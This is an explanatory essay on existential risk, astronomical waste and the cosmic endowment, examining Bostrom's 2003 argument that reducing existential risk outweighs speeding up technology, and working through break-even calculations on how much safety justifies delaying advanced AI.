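# How Ideas About Existential Risk Are Used to Argue for Faster AI Development

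## What do existential risk, astronomical waste and the cosmic endowment mean?

Existential risk, astronomical waste and the cosmic endowment are ideas from the philosophy of humanity's long-term future. Existential risk is, roughly, the danger that civilisation permanently loses its future. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that civilisation could one day use, and astronomical waste is what civilisation loses while those resources go unused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, popularised these ideas in a series of papers beginning in 2002. They now come up often in disputes over how fast companies and governments should build advanced AI.

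These ideas come up on both sides of the debate over how fast to develop AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their strongest models for six months. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, works through Bostrom's essay on astronomical waste and argues that AI should come sooner. Bostrom has written papers that support each side. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put safety far ahead of speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive and finds that they should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as a case for AI accelerationism,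 a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by whether their scope is personal, local or global, and whether the harm is endurable or terminal. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. He used the term "existential risks" for dangers that are both global and terminal, where the bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

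Extinction satisfies the first part of the definition. The second part, which is easier to overlook, covers futures in which people survive but humanity permanently loses almost all of its potential. Civilisation might collapse and never recover because earlier generations had used up the coal and ores that were easy to reach. Or a world government might acquire surveillance good enough to prevent any revolt and then forbid new technology for ever. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) classes both cases as "permanent stagnation". Its "flawed realization" class includes a future in which machines replace biological minds and run a rich, capable civilisation, but none of them is conscious, so there is arguably no one to enjoy the wealth. A further class, "subsequent ruination", covers civilisations that mature well and then go irreversibly wrong.

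The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could recover. Bostrom therefore did not count a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years or a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as existential, though either would be horrific. "Risk" means risk judged on the evidence people have at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but the people who had to decide could not be sure, so for Bostrom the test still carried an existential risk.

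Bostrom refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "humans" because he thinks the biological species is the wrong thing to track. In his view, it need not be a disaster if our descendants changed so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, and permanently preventing such change might be one. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves similarly argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that an empty Earth would be no existential catastrophe if people had settled other planets and lived comparably good lives there. The survival of some unrelated alien civilisation, however, would not make up for the end of life from Earth.

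The word "potential" in the definition is ambiguous because it means potential for something good, and people disagree about what is good. In 2002, Bostrom raised but did not settle the question of whether a desirable future has to include people now alive, many of whom would like to live to see a vastly better future. If it does, then even reaching that future smoothly in eighty years would count as an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then.

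### The cosmic endowment, and what it costs to wait

The potential at stake is so large mainly because the universe is so large. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Nothing travels faster than light, and the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a ship or signal that left today could never reach anything beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. The sphere within it holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ (a one followed by 21 zeros) and 10²³ stars. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives a lower count of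 about 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach of probes.

Working out how many people the stars could support takes further assumptions. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that contains our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ biological people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. He also assumed that one star's energy could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷, so if minds could run on computers, the figure would be about 10³⁸. His argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, only on their being huge.

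The opportunity cost of delay is the benefit lost because something arrives later than it could have. If a household leaves a new solar panel in the garage for a year, the panel will still work for decades once it is installed, but the household loses that year's electricity. Bostrom applied the same reasoning to the stars, whose energy is now going unused. He calculated that, even counting only biological humans, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second that humanity delays settling the supercluster.

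Arguments that use figures of this size usually rely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives. Bostrom applied this method to existential risk using his most cautious estimate, which leaves out lives in space or on computers. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, with lifespans of about a century, the total is 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, has an expected value of 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. With the larger estimates, far smaller changes in probability would yield the same result.

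Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. It rests on the claims that future people matter, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that what we do now can predictably improve or worsen their prospects. A donor might have to choose between bed nets, which prevent malaria deaths this year, and research to stop an engineered plague that could end civilisation. A longtermist gives heavy weight to the centuries that would follow if the plague were prevented, and may fund the research even if the nets would certainly save more people alive today.

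### Is it a loss if a happy person is never born?

These calculations leave open whose well-being should count. If a couple decides not to have a child who would have had a happy life, and their choice leaves no one else better or worse off, is the world worse?

The total view, which Greaves calls totalism in *Population axiology*, holds that one state of affairs is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. The total is the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. In an example from *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, a hundred people at level 10 and two hundred at level 5 are equally good, because each group totals 1,000 units. On this view, the outcome is worse if a couple doesn't have a child who would have been happy, because the child would have added to the total. Greaves points out that this doesn't mean the couple did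 wrong, since other considerations can easily outweigh whatever reason they had to create a happy person.

On the person-affecting view, the world is no worse without the missing child, because our acts matter only for how they affect people who exist or who will exist whatever we do, and the child is neither. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Decades later, Narveson gave the same reason for this: before someone exists, there is no one to receive the benefit of life.

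In practice, the clause about people who will exist whatever we do adds hardly anyone from future generations to the people alive now. Bostrom observes that any act with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, and therefore which people are born. Two different policies would lead to mostly different people being born, so neither policy makes those people better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

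The couple's decision can be extended to the whole species. If everyone became infertile, the people now alive could still live long and contented lives, but humanity would end with them. On the total view, this would be a greater loss than any in history, while on the person-affecting view it is hard to find any loss, since by assumption no one's life goes worse.

A violent extinction is terrible on both views, but the size of the loss differs enormously. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, if no living person would survive to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of six billion people, or 2.4 × 10¹¹ years of life. His later lower estimate for a future of biological humans was 10³⁴ years, about 4 × 10²² times as many. The choice between the views therefore greatly affects practical advice. EJT (2024) writes in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting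 views* that effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, probably spend far too much on existential risk if person-affecting views are true, and far too little if they are false.

Both views have consequences that their own supporters find hard to accept. The total view implies the repugnant conclusion: for any world of flourishing people, there is a better one with a large enough population in which every life is only just worth living. Person-affecting views have trouble explaining why creating a child whose life would be nothing but suffering would make things worse. Nearly everyone thinks it would, but that is hard to explain if existing cannot be better or worse for someone than never existing. Greaves surveys mathematical proofs that no ranking of populations can satisfy every principle that seems obvious at first, so choosing a view means choosing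 which intuition to give up.

Other writers, including Bostrom in his 2026 paper, contrast "person-affecting" with "impersonal" perspectives. In that paper, the impersonal perspective covers all the generations that might come to exist. The total view is one of several impersonal views.

### Two uses of "astronomical waste"

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development* used "astronomical waste" to mean what is lost when technological development is delayed. Bostrom argued that this loss is already happening and will continue for as long as the stars' energy goes unused.

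Later writers often used "astronomical waste" to mean something closer to losing humanity's future entirely than to delaying it. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, collects examples. Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of "the expected Astronomical Waste if humanity were rendered extinct" by an asteroid. Gwern Branwen linked to Bostrom's paper to support the statement that human extinction would lose "literally astronomical amounts of utility". In 2019 Siebe Rozendal called extinction itself an "astronomical waste". The size of the loss they described does not depend on whether the future would have started a century sooner or later.

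The drift is easy to understand, since Bostrom's paper also dealt with extinction and ranked it as the graver matter. People came to use the title as a label for his conclusion. The published summary of a talk by Bostrom (2015), *Astronomical stakes*, uses "the astronomical waste argument" in this later sense, to mean the case that reducing existential risk should come first. The EA Forum page proposes using "astronomical stakes" for the loss from extinction and "astronomical waste" only for the loss from delay. The distinction is worth keeping because, on its face, a loss from delay is a reason to hurry, while a loss from extinction is a reason to take care.

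### Superintelligence and pauses

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. A program that beats every chess player but can do nothing else falls well short. These tasks include scientific research, planning, persuasion and the design of better AI, which is why people expect superintelligence to bring both cures for ageing and new threats of human extinction.

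A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying the most advanced AI, and proposals differ over what should stop and for how long. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Five Nobel laureates were among the signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further, calling for a global ban that also covers the computing infrastructure and research on better algorithms.

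Bostrom uses "pause" to mean only a brief wait before full deployment. Under many of the assumptions in his 2026 analysis, the best course is to develop AI capability quickly and then pause in this sense. Someone who takes his advice could therefore favour both faster development and a pause.

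## What did Bostrom's 2003 paper conclude about speed and safety?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should come far ahead of speeding up technology. He first estimates what humanity loses for each second it delays settling space, a loss that seems to make faster technology the best cause to support. He then weighs that loss against the danger of never settling space at all.

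### The loss from each second of delay

The paper begins by describing suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" and wasting energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. Bostrom wanted a lower bound on this loss. An existing estimate put it at 10⁴⁶ lives per century for our supercluster of galaxies, but it assumed that a civilisation could use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing. Bostrom therefore based his own estimate on the number of stars.

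On Bostrom's assumptions, the stars of the Virgo Supercluster could power about 10³⁸ computer-run minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives are lost per second, which he gives as about 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, the same calculation with biological people gives a lower figure of over ten trillion (10¹³) lives per second. Both figures are based on starlight that goes unused and exclude the galaxies that drift beyond reach while humanity waits.

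### The argument for hurrying

In the paper's second section, Bostrom applies this to utilitarians, who think the best act is the one that produces the most well-being. For them, if the missing lives would have been good ones, their absence is an enormous loss. Anyone who brings the settlement of the supercluster forward by one second adds at least ten trillion lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. Bostrom remarks that few other good causes could hope to match that.

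He then argues that the loss should trouble other people too. The waste would still be huge for someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness, as long as they don't count a good life for less because many other people also have good lives or because it comes later. These conditions can be relaxed a little. For example, part of what makes a world good might be its diversity, which grows more slowly as the population rises. The conclusion still holds if some significant part of the value keeps adding up with each additional good life.

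Bostrom thinks the danger that humanity never reaches the stars matters far more than the danger that it arrives late. The first two sections of his paper argue for the fastest possible technological development and don't mention extinction. He starts the third by writing, "We appear to have a utilitarian argument for the greatest possible urgency", but then says that "the true lesson is a different one" because humanity might never arrive at all.

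Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace. The title mentions only the cost of delay, so a reader could easily mistake the paper for a plea to hurry, but the mistake is less excusable after reading the abstract, which includes this conclusion. Some advocates of faster AI describe the paper correctly. Barnett, for example, reports that it favours safety over speed, then disputes that this conclusion applies to AI.

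Bostrom never retracts his estimate of how much is lost through delay. He doesn't treat slowness as good in itself, and if two plans carried the same existential risk, his argument would favour the faster one. He argues that a utilitarian should choose whatever pace gives civilisation the best chance of reaching its potential, but he doesn't say what that pace is.

### Why one percentage point is worth ten million years

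Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades.

Bostrom doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. If a civilisation that settled the stars would flourish for a billion years, each about as good as any other, starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of the total value. Raising the chance of getting that total by one percentage point would gain 1% of it in expectation, which cancels out the loss.

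The true figure is higher for two reasons. The future could last several billion years, and a delay costs something only if civilisation survives to suffer it. Let *p* be the chance of survival without the delay and *T* the length of the future. A delay of *d* years that raises *p* by one percentage point breaks even when

(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) = *pT*, so *d* = 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01).

If *T* is a billion years and survival is almost certain, *d* is about 10 million years. If the chance of survival is only 50%, *d* is nearly 20 million years.

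The same calculation gives the smallest gain in safety that would justify a given delay. Ten years is a hundred-millionth of a billion years, so a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than about a millionth of one percentage point. Bostrom therefore states that "even the slightest effect on the probability of eventual colonization" outweighs any effect on its date. He writes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", and that the instruction to maximise expected utility can be simplified to "Minimize existential risk!".

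The number of people doesn't affect the break-even point, because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally. The break-even point is 10 million years whether the future holds 10³⁸ minds at a time or ten billion people on one planet. The astronomical figures measure how much is at stake, but on these premises the length of the future determines whether to hurry or take care. Someone who cites 10²⁹ lives per second as a reason for haste has not yet given a reason to prefer haste to safety.

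Ord reaches the same result with a more general model in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Faster progress shifts the curve to the left. A lower risk of extinction in the near term raises the expected area by some percentage. Speed is then worth more than safety only if it brings progress forward by a percentage of humanity's future that is larger than the percentage gain in the chance of survival. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is a relative gain of 1.25%, so in a billion-year future progress would have to arrive 12.5 million years sooner to match it.

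Ord's comparison assumes that humanity spends most of its future on a high plateau. If the good times came instead in one very high, narrow peak, arriving early could be worth more. He thinks the peak would have to be extreme to change the ranking.

Bostrom hasn't retracted the result. His 2026 paper deals only with people now alive, but in it he summarises the 2003 paper as showing that very long delays can in theory be best from an impersonal point of view, provided they lower existential risk. He leaves an impersonal analysis of when to launch superintelligence for future work. He had also separated the two perspectives in the 2003 paper, which ends with a section on what changes if only existing people count.

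### What the ranking depends on

Bostrom's inference depends on five premises: value adds up across people, the future lives are worth living, the delay is short compared with the future, the future is very long once humanity has avoided the immediate danger, and later years count for about as much as earlier ones. Some of these premises, if false, would weaken the inference much more than others.

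Weakening the first does little to help the case for speed. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a critique of Bostrom's ranking discussed below, describes a view on which each addition to total well-being matters less than the last, so that the value of the world approaches a ceiling. If a civilisation would come close to that ceiling within its first million years, starting a century late would lose almost none of the value, while extinction before it got going would still lose nearly all of it. This view lowers the stakes overall, but it weakens the case for hurrying more than the case for safety.

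Bostrom calls it a weak, or undemanding, assumption that future lives would be worth living, since people commonly suppose that most lives today already are. An EA Forum post, *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste*, disputes this. It argues that people thrive only in rather specific conditions and that technology keeps outpacing the wisdom to use it. For example, the British who burned coal for their factories didn't know they were warming the planet, and Thai politicians who wanted cheap electricity from a dam didn't foresee that 44 species would disappear from a national park. The post concludes that nobody can assume lives in the distant future will be good, though it doesn't predict that they will be bad.

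I find it hard to see how this could help the case for speed.

If nobody can tell whether the lives that delay prevents would be good, then preventing them is not clearly a loss, and the figure of ten trillion lives per second is not a reason to hurry. The claim that technology outpaces wisdom, if anything, supports caution.

Bostrom's argument supports delaying advanced technology for the sake of safety, even for a very long time, but it does not support abandoning it. A civilisation that delayed for ever would stagnate permanently, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

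### Changing one premise at a time

The conclusion depends mostly on the remaining premises, a long future and little or no discounting. The table shows the longest delay worth accepting to cut existential risk by one percentage point if survival is otherwise nearly certain and the benefits of the new technology start soon.

| Assumption about the future | Delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| It lasts a billion years | 10 million years |
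| It lasts a million years | 10,000 years |
| It lasts a thousand years | 10 years |
| It lasts a billion years, but value is discounted by 1% a year | About 1 year |
| Every later century carries a 0.1% risk of extinction | About 1,000 years |
| Every later century carries a 20% risk of extinction | About 5 years |

Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed holds even if humanity's future is much shorter than he assumed. Ord calculates that if humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical species, bringing progress forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. A ten-year delay that removes one percentage point of risk roughly breaks even only if humanity has about a thousand years left. Someone who expects humanity to end within a century or two,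 whatever anyone does, has much more reason to favor speed.

**A high discount rate** means that safety no longer automatically takes priority over speed. Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At 1% a year, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the value of everything that follows, which is as much as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth. At 3%, a delay of about four months loses that much. A ten-year pause at 3% would lose about a quarter of the value of the future. To make up for that, it would have to raise the chance of survival from, say, 60% to about 81%, which some pauses might do.

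Bostrom writes that his conclusion could accommodate some discounting, but he says this in the second section, where the conclusion is that delay wastes an enormous amount of value. The ranking of safety over speed is more sensitive to discounting. Even a discount rate of one part in a million per year would cut the 10 million years to about 10,000.

But a high discount rate also defeats the argument for speed based on settling space. If large-scale settlement is two thousand years away, a 3% annual rate divides its value by about 5 × 10²⁵, which far more than cancels out a population ten trillion times larger than Earth's. Only the welfare of the next few generations still counts for much. Someone who discounts this steeply may still want AI soon for its medicines and wealth, but can't also appeal to ten trillion lives per second.

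Discounting well-being also may not make sense. Economists have good reasons to discount money, Ord notes, since people can invest it in the meantime and later recipients will probably be richer, but neither reason applies to well-being itself. Experiments suggest that people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches someone else, such as a member of a future generation. *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies*, a forum thread about the field that looks for ways to speed up progress, quotes Ord's objection that defending speed with a discount rate would amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

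The most serious of the three tests is a steady later risk of extinction, because many people who worry about existential risk think this risk is high. The philosopher David Thorstad examines it in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Reducing this century's risk by an amount *f* is then worth *fv*/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, cutting it to 19% for this century alone is worth a twentieth of a century, or five years. If the risk is 0.1%, the same one-point cut would be worth a thousand years, but it would be impossible because the whole risk is less than one point.

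The more dangerous someone thinks the world will remain, the less each percentage point of risk removed now is worth, because some later disaster will probably destroy whatever is saved this century. Thorstad also considers the case where the value of each century grows with the square of time. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth less than five times the value of the present century when the risk is 20%, but almost 50,000 times that value when it is 0.2%. This growth also makes an early start more valuable, so it doesn't restore safety's huge advantage over speed.

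Bostrom's 2003 paper estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. That estimate assumes something like the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. For civilisation to last a billion years on average, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is not well supported. If he is right, the paper's case for ranking safety above speed is much weaker, although a one-point reduction in risk could still be worth years of delay.

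Whether this favours speed depends on where the later danger comes from. The date of an asteroid impact doesn't depend on technological progress, so a civilisation that develops late has fewer good years before it. But if advanced technology causes the catastrophe, faster progress also brings the catastrophe forward. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, an essay by Ord, compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the great songs sooner but hears the same music minus one song. When the danger comes from technology in this way, a delay loses nothing overall, and the table's last two rows understate how long it is worth waiting. Ord allows for exceptions, for instance if progress improves defences faster than it increases dangers.

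### The 2013 rule of thumb

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom turned the conclusion into a rule of thumb he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He intended it for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, not only the utilitarians he had addressed in 2003.

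The rule does not account for time, so an acceptable outcome in 2200 counts for exactly as much as one in 2100. On the 2003 premises this simplification is nearly harmless, since a century is only a ten-millionth of a billion years. But because the rule has no term for losses from delay, applying it will not reveal whether one of those premises has failed.

Critics have concentrated on a different simplification, the rule's equal treatment of all acceptable outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a counterexample. In it, terrorists could soon have bioweapons able to kill everyone, and governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction by forming a strong world government. But that government would make the future 5% worse at every later time. If surviving without it is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. Under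 maxipok, governments should still accept it, because doing so removes the risk of extinction.

Bostrom defends the idea of existential risk as most useful when likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad. He suggests that many civilisations that start out good enough would approach the best possible course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that there is little reason to expect this. A dictator who could never be removed might learn what is morally best and not care, and the future could then end up almost anywhere between terrible and excellent.

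If this objection succeeds, Bostrom's rule leaves out something important, but not speed. The proposals in the same critique include working on the values and institutions that might become permanent this century. One measure listed there is to alter the timing of advanced AI, perhaps through international limits on computing power, so that humanity has more time to deliberate. A decade spent that way would be a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so it would be worth it even if it made the rest only very slightly better.

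## How much of the reachable universe does a year of delay lose?

Ord estimates that the expansion of space puts about three galaxies a year permanently out of humanity's reach. That is an immense loss by earthly standards, but only about one part in 5 billion of what humanity could reach. Some people cite this loss to argue that advanced AI must come as soon as possible, because every year of waiting shrinks what civilisation can ever have. However, the fraction lost determines how much extra safety would justify the wait.

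### The argument at full strength

The waste of starlight that Bostrom described in 2003 ends once someone arrives to use it. Losing a galaxy is worse because we lose everything it would ever have supplied. Once the space between us and a galaxy expands too fast for light to cross, no later invention can let us reach it.

The argument involves AI because intergalactic travel probably requires it. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) sketches a way to settle every reachable galaxy with self-replicating probes, each guided by an AI. Automated factories would first spend about 31 years turning the planet Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors. Launching the lightest probes in the paper would then use at most six hours of the Sun's output. If departure could follow advanced AI that soon, delaying AI by a year would delay departure by about a year, and three more galaxies would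 become unreachable.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) grants that this might seem to push humanity towards "a grand strategy of haste", but he rejects that strategy because the relative loss is so small.

### Galaxies that pass beyond reach

The radius of the reachable region, now 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is three divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion.

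At that rate, Ord calculates, a million-year delay would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, a 50-million-year delay 1%, and a billion-year delay about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be reachable. These percentages are much the same for ships travelling at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

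The speed of the ships matters far more than the date they leave. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) puts the reachable share at 72% of the theoretical maximum for probes at 90% of light speed, and 97% at 99% of light speed. A civilisation that took a hundred million years to raise its probes' speed from 90% to 99% would lose 2% of the galaxies to the delay but gain a third more from the extra speed. Armstrong and Sandberg find that speed makes an even bigger difference, because their probes coast and the expansion of space slows them down. They calculate that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%.

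People on the EA Forum also cite a figure of one part in 10 billion per year, without a derivation. No published source for it has been found. One guess is that it comes from dividing one galaxy lost per year by 10 billion reachable galaxies. The figure is half of Ord's, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

### Stars that burn their fuel

The loss from starlight depends on what a civilisation can do with a star. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could exploit black holes would therefore value a star mostly for its mass. The Sun's output in a year is roughly a trillionth of the energy that such a civilisation could extract from the Sun, a loss about 200 times smaller than the loss from expansion.

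A civilisation that could only collect starlight would lose more. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so a year's delay would lose about one part in 5 billion of its remaining light, roughly doubling the total loss. Smaller stars last much longer, some for trillions of years.

A civilisation may also not need to use its energy soon after securing it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic point out that the energy needed for a given computation is proportional to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. A civilisation of computer-run minds might therefore gather its fuel early and run those minds mostly much later. Other researchers have questioned how useful this would be, and hardware may not work at such low temperatures. Even if waiting to use the fuel is worthwhile, that is no reason to delay gathering it.

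### Territory that others claim first

Bostrom wrote in a footnote to the 2003 paper that the larger the region, the less certain it is that no one else will have colonised parts of it before humanity arrives. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) quantified this possibility in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They model "grabby" civilisations, which all expand at the same high speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop only when they meet each other.

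The model is meant to explain why humanity has appeared so early. Many stars will burn for far longer than the Sun, and if intelligent life needs several unlikely evolutionary steps, most of it should arise much later. But if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, latecomers will have no empty space to arise in. Hanson and colleagues fit the model to the history of life on Earth, the date of humanity's appearance and the absence of visible alien territory. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

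We can roughly estimate the yearly loss from those dates. If rivals halt our expansion after *T* years, and the settled volume grows with the cube of time, then starting a year late loses at most about 3/*T* of the territory. This is one part in 70 million if we meet them in 200 million years, and one part in 670 million if we meet them in 2 billion. The larger of these losses is about 75 times the loss from cosmic expansion alone.

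Competition reduces the number of galaxies lost to each year of delay, even though it increases the fraction of humanity's potential share that is lost. If that share is only 100,000 galaxies, losing one part in 70 million each year means losing one galaxy every 700 years, instead of three a year. The number falls because the distant galaxies that move out of reach would have gone to someone else anyway. Judging urgency by the number of galaxies lost would therefore wrongly suggest that competition makes delay matter less.

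### How much safety justifies ten years?

The earlier break-even calculation works for any small rate of loss. If *p* is the chance of survival without a delay and ℓ is the share of the future's value lost per year, a delay of *d* years breaks even when it raises the chance of survival by about *p*ℓ*d*.

If survival is otherwise almost certain and each year of delay loses one billionth of the reachable universe, a ten-year delay breaks even if it raises the chance of survival by one millionth of a percentage point. If the yearly loss is one ten-billionth, an increase of one ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough.

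| Source of the loss | Share lost per year | Cut in risk that justifies ten years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Figure circulating on the EA Forum | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000001 |
| Galaxies passing beyond reach | 1 in 5 billion | 0.0000002 |
| One year missed out of a billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |
| Rivals met in 200 million years | 1 in 70 million | 0.000014 |
| A deliberately high rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

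The last row shows how large the yearly loss would have to be to justify hurrying. If a ten-year pause removed one percentage point of risk, hurrying would be better only if each year of delay lost more than a thousandth of the future, which is 5 million times the yearly loss from delayed expansion. Even if the pause removed only a hundredth of a percentage point, the yearly loss would have to be 50,000 times larger than it is.

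The calculation doesn't show that any particular pause would make AI safer. A pause that left the risk unchanged would lose the galaxies for nothing, and one that raised the risk would be worse.

### Why the number of galaxies misleads

Because the reachable universe is so large, a year of delay loses a vast amount in absolute terms but only a tiny fraction of the total. A trustee of a $5 billion fund would not skip a safety check to save one dollar, even if each dollar could buy a great deal.

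About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A ten-year delay loses about 30 of them, while a one-percentage-point risk of losing everything is an expected loss of 200 million. Someone who mentions only the 30 is giving a true figure but omitting the one it should be compared with. The 30-galaxy figure is useful for comparing faster technology with some ordinary good cause, provided that neither affects existential risk.

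Michael Dickens (2024), in the post *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, reports hearing that AI must come soon, even if the risk is high, because the reachable universe is shrinking. Dickens is 95% confident that this argument makes no sense once one does the sums. Dickens supposes that the reachable region will be usable for another billion years, that its volume grows with the cube of time, and that making superintelligence safe takes a 100-year delay. On these assumptions, civilisation would still get 99.99997% of the region. The 0.00003% lost is about a thirtieth of 0.001%, which Dickens calls an incredibly optimistic estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The assumptions favour the argument for haste, since they imply a yearly loss about fifteen times Ord's estimate.

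Dickens adds that the outer edge of the region is worth very little compared with the whole. This is right for a year's delay, which removes a shell just one light year thick. A much thicker shell would matter more, because half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius.

A commenter on the EA Forum complains that accelerationists seem never to read as far as section III of Bostrom's paper, where he ranks safety above speed. The complaint is fair for anyone who quotes only the lives lost per second, but not for Barnett.

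### What could change the result

The estimate of three galaxies a year assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord considers what follows if it doesn't. If the acceleration didn't last, there might be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, and the argument for hurrying would lose its premise. If dark energy grew stronger, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so civilisation would face a deadline. Current measurements would still put that deadline tens of billions of years away, too far off for a decade's delay to matter.

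Competition from nearby rivals could make a delay matter much more. A ten-year delay would lose 1% of humanity's eventual territory only if rivals halted our expansion within about 3,000 years. Since nothing travels faster than light, those rivals would already have to be inside the Milky Way.

The apparently empty sky is some evidence against this. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from more than 2.5 million galaxies. We see no sign that any did, which suggests that expanding civilisations are rare. However, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without building anything large enough for astronomers to notice, so the lack of visible signs is weaker evidence than it seems. Ord describes how a civilisation could deliberately hide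 by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until its light would arrive too late to warn anyone.

The break-even point hardly moves if the rivals would live good lives in the galaxies they settle. On the total view, arriving second would then be a smaller loss for humanity, but human extinction would also be a smaller loss, because the rivals would eventually settle humanity's share too. Both losses shrink by about the same factor.

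A hidden rival civilisation could therefore exist nearby, and this is the best remaining reason to think that a few years could matter. But a civilisation that had already crossed interstellar space would probably be thousands or millions of years ahead of us, so leaving ten years sooner would be unlikely to change who ended up with the galaxy.

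## Who uses these ideas to call for faster AI, and in what words?

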